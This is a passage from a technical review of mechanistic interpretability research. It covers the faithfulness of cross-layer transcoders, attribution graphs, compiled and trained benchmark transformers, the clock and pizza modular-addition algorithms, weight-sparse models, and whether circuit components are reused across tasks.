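The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 switches on a signal $p$, and the MLP in layer 2 switches on $q$ whenever it receives $p$. A faithful description has one feature in each layer. But a cross-layer feature can write to both layers, so a single feature in layer 1 can supply both $p$ and $q$. In the training objective of Ameisen and colleagues, each active feature adds a penalty of $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert a)$, where $W$ combines all its output weights, $a$ is its activation and $c$ is a constant.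 If the two separate features would each add $\tanh(k)$, and their output weights are equally large, the combined feature adds $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,k)$, which is always less than $2\tanh(k)$. The combined feature gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty, but the description no longer shows that $q$ depends on $p$.

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen this kind of compression and regarded it partly as an advantage. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. It also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains this loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

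It is still unclear how often this happens in large models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* came out of a one-week research sprint, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. In that evidence, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Better tests of behaviour would not settle which is right, because different circuits can produce the same output on every input. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, points out that two systems could both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

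In the Dallas example, the criticism weakens the evidence for the direct connection from Dallas to Austin more than the evidence for the intermediate "Texas" step. A tool that favours short routes could show a false direct connection, but it is less likely to show a false intermediate step, and the California experiment also supports the "Texas" step.

The interventions also have limits. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Across many tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar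 one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew in later layers, so a long chain in an attribution graph is less trustworthy than any single link in it.

### Attribution graphs in newer models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building attribution graphs of open-weight models, so researchers elsewhere could apply the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds a library designed to make cross-layer transcoders practical at larger scales. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images and text. The paper uses a separate transcoder for each layer, which avoids the specific problem with cross-layer features, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

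*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses feature circuits in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to study planning, a behaviour Lindsey and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were often active before the second line began. Injecting a different planned word into 25 poems made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their transcoder missed the features. Computing a graph for the Qwen models takes from a few seconds to a minute or two, while expert interpretation takes two hours, so the human work is the main obstacle to checking whether a circuit recurs over hundreds of prompts.

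### Taking a circuit beyond its original prompts

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in at least one context. Wang and colleagues compare theirs to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries about others. That comparison depends on other models being similar enough to the one studied. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, a small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name. Even in GPT-2 small, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time.

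The graph of a single prompt can also make a mechanism look more specific than it is. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the graphs would therefore understate how much the three computations share.

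Hanna and colleagues tested most directly where a circuit stops working. They kept the greater-than circuit, ablated everything else and tried new prompts. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, and 88.9% on a sentence about the price range of a luxury good. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising series of numbers ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"). On that prompt the model also used MLP 7 and two more attention heads, and adding them to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%.

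On other prompts, the model's use of the circuit did not match the circuit's name. For "17YY is smaller than 17", a larger number would be correct, but the model repeated YY and relied on a different set of components. For "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", a smaller number would be correct, but the model used the greater-than circuit anyway and gave a larger one. "Computes greater-than" accurately describes the circuit on the prompts used to find it, but "continues a range upwards" may fit the wider set better, since the circuit seems to respond to prompts that look like ranges whether or not the answer should be larger.

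## Small models whose mechanism is known or constrained

Researchers cannot check the IOI or greater-than circuit against GPT-2 small's true mechanism, because that mechanism is unknown. When they test a new search method on these circuits, they are comparing one reconstruction with another. They can avoid this problem with small models by writing a mechanism directly into the weights, analysing a network so simple that little remains unexplained, or restricting training so that circuits stay small.

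### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations, which change the value at each position separately, become MLPs. Select-aggregate operations, which choose positions by a rule and average the values there, become attention heads. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a later head averages these numbers over the positions up to the current one. For "xacx", the result at the last position is 2 out of 4.

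In such a model, the roles, the wiring and the order of the steps are known in advance. The compiler places each operation in a layer after the operations it depends on, and arranges independent operations in parallel where it can. It also gives each intermediate result its own dimensions of the residual stream.

Recovering the program is not straightforward, even from weights this tidy. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover programs from compiled weights. The network returned the exact program in more than 30% of cases, and a program with the same behaviour in more than 70%. Where a recovered program behaves like the original but is not identical, some of the differences may be trivial, but a test of behaviour alone would miss all of them, including any that change the order of the steps.

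Compiled models are also unrealistic. Most of their weights are zero, and they don't use superposition, meaning they never store several features in overlapping directions as trained networks are thought to do. Lindner and colleagues made them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped features they did not need and stored the less important ones in superposition. But compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, including any components that do nothing.

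### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural-looking networks to carry out known circuits. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each step of the target program to particular components, then patched activations during training (interchange interventions) and penalised the network whenever its output differed from what the program would produce after the same patch.

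This was not enough, because a network can pass every such test while components with no assigned role also influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping the value of an unassigned component changes the output. With this addition, the components outside the circuit had little effect. The failure of the simpler method is a warning for circuit research in general, because confirming that named components behave exactly as described does not establish that they alone produce the answer.

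The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the training data, because training does not necessarily stop the unassigned components from affecting the answer on other inputs. So even when researchers choose the circuit themselves, they know it is the right one only for prompts like those used in training. Replacing unassigned components with zeros also changed the output, although replacing them with averages did not. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean the circuits are not entirely true, but it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

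They then ran five search methods on 16 of the models and compared the edges each one found with the true circuit. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. Earlier comparisons on manually found circuits had not shown which was better. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on large ones either. The EAP result is a reason to doubt this. They found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every intervention test. EAP relies on gradients, so its failure may be partly due to the training method. Success on these models is also hard to extrapolate, because each model has only one circuit, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. *Tracking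 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses both compiled transformers and these more realistic versions as test cases.

### Modular addition: the clock and the pizza

Networks that learn their own solution are a harder test. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must give the remainder $c$ when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, where $p = 12$.

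Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task in 2023 and found that it used trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. It has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. The embedding of $a$ contains $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number. An ordinary clock has $p = 12$ and $k = 1$.
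2. Add the angles, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

A network usually does this for several values of $k$ at once and adds the results. The correct answer scores highly for every $k$, while a wrong answer that scores highly for one $k$ tends to score poorly for another.

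Step 2 requires the network to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies attention weights by values. Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer whose constant attention cannot multiply this way. They found that it learned a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

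$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

For a given answer, all these averages lie on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both equal 2. The average for 1 + 1 points towards 1 o'clock, and the average for 8 + 6 points the opposite way, towards 7 o'clock. The network therefore has to find the line while ignoring which side of the centre the point is on. This requires something like an absolute value, which an MLP can easily compute. The resulting logit is

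$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle, their average is at the centre and carries no information about the answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same average. Networks can compensate by running several copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel with different values of $k$, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. In a network with $p = 59$, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three together gave 91.4%.

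The clock and pizza algorithms both begin with circular embeddings, so finding a circle does not show which one a network uses, but two other measurements do. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either embedding by the same small amount has the same effect on a logit, which is not true of the clock. The correct answer's logit should also depend on $a - b$ in a pizza but not in a clock.

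| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Independence of the correct logit from $a - b$ (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's logits after Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle. The clock formula explained about 75%, which would have looked like a reasonable fit if nobody had known of an alternative.

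Attention alone does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms as they varied the network's width and how much it could use attention. Some networks learned other solutions, with embeddings that did not form circles. All this variety comes from one-layer networks trained on the same simple task. At a coarse level, the clock and the pizza are the same pipeline (embed the numbers, combine them, read off the answer), so whether the mechanism is universal depends on how much detail the description of the combining step includes.

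### One family of solutions, different choices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question from modular addition to groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Their proposed algorithm uses representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiplies them in its MLP, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit

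$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$ and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the logit becomes $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, the clock's formula multiplied by two.

Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations, and each one gives a separate circuit. A network can learn any selection of them and add their outputs. For the group of rearrangements of five objects, the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two, called "sign" and "standard". Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The embeddings were consistent with this, having only 17 independent dimensions out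 of a possible 120. Sixteen were for the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices and one was for the sign representation.

Chughtai and colleagues trained more networks with other random seeds and architectures. The same family of solutions recurred, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same circuits. They conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

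This conclusion depends on having identified the right family. The logits are weaker evidence than they look, because the clock formula explained 75% of a pizza network's logits. The ablations and embeddings add support, but a rival that computes $\rho(ab)$ with some extra factor, as the pizza does, might pass many of the same tests. If the family is right, the result is still unusually clear, because mathematics gives the full list of possible circuits. Nobody has such a list for IOI or factual recall, so it is harder to tell whether two different circuits found there are versions of one solution.

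### The smallest IOI circuits

Adhikari's tiny attention-only transformers show how small an IOI circuit can be. In the symbolic task, each input has two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are only 60 possible inputs.

A single attention head attended about equally to both names and copied both, giving each a probability of around 50%. Splitting the same number of parameters between two heads in one layer brought accuracy to 100%, with one head adding the names and the other contrasting them. The improvement therefore came from attending in two ways at once.

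GPT-2 small uses separate stages to detect the repeated name, pass the result on and copy the remaining name. The two-head model has none of these stages. Adhikari suggests that large models may have more complex circuits than a task needs because they have to learn many tasks at once.

Another explanation is that the symbolic task is much easier. The names always occupy the same positions, and the additive head uses this. When Adhikari gave all names the same embedding, the head still attended to the same positions. A model trained without positional information reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads behaved alike instead of specialising. Natural sentences put names in many different positions, so the heads might not specialise in the same way there. The 100% accuracy was also measured on the training data, because every training batch contained all 60 inputs.

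Gupta and colleagues' simplified IOI model has a third arrangement, a three-stage chain of duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. They imposed this chain through training, so the model is not evidence that a network would learn the chain on its own.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The tasks so far are much simpler than predicting text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on a broader task, predicting Python code, and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over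 many neurons.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target with the rest of the model held at its average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task dropped severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

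The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Each edge here is a single weight, while an edge in ACDC joins whole heads and MLPs, so this circuit is far more detailed than a nine-edge ACDC circuit would be.

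Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. These are some of the best tests of any circuit in this literature, because the explanation predicted failures outside the prompts used to find it.

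These examples are favourable, however. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. In the bracket circuit, they removed a later layer that mostly repeated an earlier layer's signal, then rescaled the earlier signal to compensate, so some redundancy remained even in a model with so few weights. The circuits also do not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable.

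With the total number of parameters held fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), supports the claim that the remaining weights are easier to understand, reporting that a substantial fraction of them can be interpreted individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models.

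### Different templates, different circuits

Smaller circuits would be more useful if each one covered a whole task. A model with few spare weights might have to handle every wording of a task in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested this on Gao and colleagues' models, using a refined version of EAP-IG.

Each of the two coding tasks had several templates. In the quotation-mark task, the string might be inside a print statement, a function call, an error message or a nested loop. The rule is always to close the string with the kind of mark that opened it. But the sparse models used different circuits for different templates, as did ordinary language models in the same study.

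Wu and colleagues then measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either) in models with different degrees of sparsity. Overlap between templates rose substantially as the models became sparser, but overlap between circuits for different tasks rose about as much as overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. The circuits for different templates may be merging, or sparser models may be using the same components for more purposes. Wu and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

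Overlap could also rise by chance, simply because a sparser model has fewer working connections for two circuits to draw from. If two circuits each contain 100 edges drawn at random from 10,000, their expected overlap is about 0.5%. If only 1,000 edges are available, it is about 5%. Without the comparison between tasks, a rise like this could be mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism.

Gao and colleagues found a nine-edge circuit for the quotation-mark task by looking for the smallest circuit that works on average across the task. Wu and colleagues ranked edges by their importance for each prompt and found a different circuit for each template. Both results could hold if the templates share a few important edges and differ in the rest. Two circuits of 100 edges with nine in common have an overlap of less than 5%, even if those nine account for most of the performance on the task. Running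 the nine-edge circuit alone on each template would help test this explanation. If it worked on all of them, the low overlap would come mostly from less important edges, but if it failed on some, the original description would be too general.

### From small models to ordinary language models

There is encouraging but limited evidence that mechanisms found in small models also occur in other models. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit in their sparse model to predict an error on long lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same error. The dense models may therefore also average over the context, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too. Sparse and dense models also predict largely the same tokens poorly, but they could do so for different reasons.

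In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Some interpretable changes therefore carry over, but training pushed the two models to match, so we can't infer much from this about whether they would have developed the same circuits independently.

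The mechanism for arithmetic seems not to carry over from small models to general language models. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez on transformers trained to add numbers with several digits. These models split the task into parallel streams, one per digit. General language models appear to add with the large collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. Both methods are parallel, but their parts do different jobs. A model trained only on addition can learn a neat procedure that a model trained on ordinary text may never need.

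Small models are therefore more useful for showing how generalisation can fail than for predicting which circuit a large model will contain. If a slight change to a one-layer network can replace the Clock algorithm for modular addition with the Pizza algorithm, similar behaviour is not enough reason to assume that two language models share an algorithm. They might still share one, since training on varied text could favour some mechanisms much more strongly than training on modular addition does, but this has to be tested on the language models themselves.

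## Reuse of components and subcircuits across tasks

Circuit explanations would be far more useful if their parts did the same job on many tasks. If a model used a different mechanism for every task, the circuits for all its tasks would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for evidence against this possibility by comparing IOI with a second task. Finding the same attention head in two circuits isn't enough evidence, because the head may do a different job in each, or a job that every task needs.

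### IOI and Colored Objects

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives a solved example to show the format, then describes three objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks for the colour of one of them. These prompts are worded very differently from IOI prompts, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it. Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on Colored Objects.

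They first confirmed by path patching that GPT-2 medium has the IOI circuit. The roles were the same as in the small model, with one notable difference. The negative mover head in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model choose the right one. They then traced Colored Objects to a circuit with three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question ("pencil") appeared earlier.
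2. Content-gatherer heads, mainly in layers 11 and 12, bring information about that object to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads use this information to attend to the right colour and copy it.

The first and last steps use mostly the same heads as IOI. In the middle step, content gatherers replace the inhibition heads and steer the movers towards the right answer instead of away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

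Merullo and colleagues take the most important 2% of heads for each task and report that 25 of 32 (78%) appear in both circuits. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 32 therefore seem to be all the heads found in either circuit, which would make 78% a Jaccard overlap.

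To see whether any two circuits would overlap this much, Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for greater-than and a task about capital cities ("The capital of France is"). Only 4 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also appeared in the Colored Objects circuit, as did 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit. But at least half the components in each of these two circuits are MLPs, which could not count as shared because the searches for IOI and Colored Objects covered only attention heads. Among heads alone, the greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 9 with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 7, all of them movers. The Jaccard overlaps are about 12% and 13%, still far below the 78% for IOI and Colored Objects. But 78% is not a typical figure, because they chose Colored Objects for a strategy that already looked similar to the one in the IOI circuit.

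### Supplying the missing step

GPT-2 medium always answers the Colored Objects question with one of the three colours listed, but picks the right one only about half the time. An inhibition signal against the wrong colours would help. The inhibition heads are active on this task, but they attend to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong ones. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is doing nothing.

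Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, half their attention on each, and left everything else to run as usual:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. Accuracy is the least informative part of the result, though, because the intervention depends on knowing which colours are wrong, and pointing the negative mover at those colours was bound to help.

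The response of the mover heads is much better evidence, because nobody edited them. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the movers' attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. A hierarchical claim needs this kind of evidence, because it shows that heads found in sentences about people giving things away responded in the same way to the same signal in a list of coloured objects.

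Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model doesn't send this signal by itself because the information about which object the question asks for comes too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so that information may not be ready before the inhibition heads run. If so, a model can contain a reusable subcircuit and still fail to use it on a task whose earlier steps finish in too late a layer.

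Sharing also becomes harder to see in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the ten for Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Comparing the lists alone would miss that five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did the same job on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, although they were not among the most important heads for that task.

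### Counting in numerals, words and months

Two tasks may also share an abstraction. "1 2 3", "one two three" and "January February March" are all ordered sequences, and a model could continue them with the same components. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) tested this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March", using the same sentence templates for numbers and months. They repeatedly removed components whose removal did little harm to performance, replacing each one's output with its average output over prompts with shuffled sequences, until the circuit performed at about 80% of the full model's level.

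The circuits for all three tasks contained the same core. Lan and colleagues propose that head 4.4 (layer 4, head 4) detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 brings this information to the end of the prompt, head 9.1 attends to the latest member, and MLP 9 produces the next one. Removing any of these three heads from its circuit had these effects on performance:

| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
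|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | −35% | −28% | −43% |

Removing MLP 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on every task. Lan and colleagues used the logit lens and found that, on most prompts, the correct answer became the top prediction only after this MLP. MLP 9 is also part of the greater-than circuit, so it may handle numerical order more generally, or it may just be important for most things GPT-2 small does.

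The evidence for the roles is uneven. In a prompt with months in order but numerals out of order, head 4.4 linked the months to one another and did not link the numerals, which supports its label well. Head 9.1 raises the score of the next number when given a number, but Lan and colleagues suspect it may only strengthen an answer that MLP 9 produces, or act as a backup.

They found similar attention heads in Llama-2-7B and tested whether these matter for other kinds of problem. Removing the heads of any one of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on 92 to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions they tried. Removing random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. Removing the circuit heads also made the model fail almost completely on sequences that rise by 2, 3, 10 or 100.

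Lan and colleagues take this to mean that continuing sequences and doing arithmetic share circuits. The comparison with random heads shows that the model needs the sequence heads more than most others for these problems. But heads that the model needs for almost any task would give the same result, and the full Llama circuits, with 80 to 100 components each, could include many such heads. To show that the shared components are specific to numbers, one would have to remove them and find that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

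### Joining circuits for string edits

If a model builds complex abilities out of simpler ones, combining the circuits for two simple tasks might produce a circuit for a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this, and theirs is the most direct attempt so far to test hierarchical composition. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings. It has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, unlike the GPT models. Six of its ten operations work on a single string:

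| Operation | Output for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask $m$ over the individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Where $m_i = 1$, the activation $z_i$ keeps its value, and where $m_i = 0$, its average $\tilde z_i$ over prompts for that operation takes its place:

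$$z_i \;\to\; m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde z_i .$$

The mask is trained to match the full model's output, with a penalty for every activation it keeps. On four Tracr models, the method recovered every neuron in the true circuit.

A circuit can appear to work on a second task only because the two tasks have similar outputs. Mondorf and colleagues ran each circuit on the other operations and scored its match with the full model from 0 to 1. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap because it was still copying, and copy and swap give the same output everywhere except at the first and last positions. Where the outputs differ, it scored 0.01. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could all copy well. Copy has the smallest circuit, and most of it lies inside the others. This fits the idea that the larger circuits use copying as a step, although it doesn't show that they do.

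Overlap in components also predicted function poorly. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they performed worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did.

Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belongs to either. Some of the joined circuits could do things that neither could do alone:

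| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap, reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The striking result in the first row might occur because the model starts to repeat the string and then switches to reversing it after one pass, which would produce echo's output. Mondorf and colleagues more cautiously suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activations towards a form that suits some other task the model can do.

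The joined circuit's size may explain some or all of the 78%. The full model performs echo almost perfectly, and a joined circuit contains more of the full model than either of its parts, so some abilities should return as a circuit grows, regardless of which activations are added. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the 78% comes from size alone.

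The last two rows of the table also seem to count against composition, because a circuit that works as a unit should keep working when another is added. But part of this loss may come from the method, which replaces activations outside both circuits with their averages on the first circuit's task. The largest losses tend to be on the second circuit's task. When Mondorf and colleagues combined the reverse and echo circuits, accuracy on reverse fell only from 96% to 80%, while accuracy on echo fell from 93% to 6%.

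The experiment also tests something weaker than hierarchical composition in the sense used here. It puts two circuits side by side, but doesn't check that one receives the other's output and uses it as a single step. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is narrower but comes closer to testing this, because it follows a signal from one group of heads into another. The string-edit results are good evidence that a model's abilities depend on combinations of parts that individual circuits don't reveal, but only suggestive evidence that those parts are modules.

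### Consistency and specificity

None of these studies systematically tested whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions.

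They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. For example $i$, the circuit $C_i$ contains the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

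To measure specificity, Li and Subramani removed whole task circuits by setting their outputs to zero, and tested the model on 200 new examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ after removing the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares the damage from its own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

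A gap near zero means another task's circuit does as much damage as the task's own. Li and Subramani repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the units. Each model has between 229,000 and 350,000 of these neurons, compared with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

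| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how much more accuracy drops after removing the circuit than after removing a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs, as a fraction of normal accuracy. By this standard test, most of the circuits matter. But the component circuits recur from example to example without being specific to their task, while the neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

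The component result follows from how much the circuits overlap. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, and in the Gemma models some pairs were identical. This overlap could come from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components. If MLP blocks score highest on every task, almost every circuit will consist of nearly all the MLPs, and removing one task's circuit would damage any ability.

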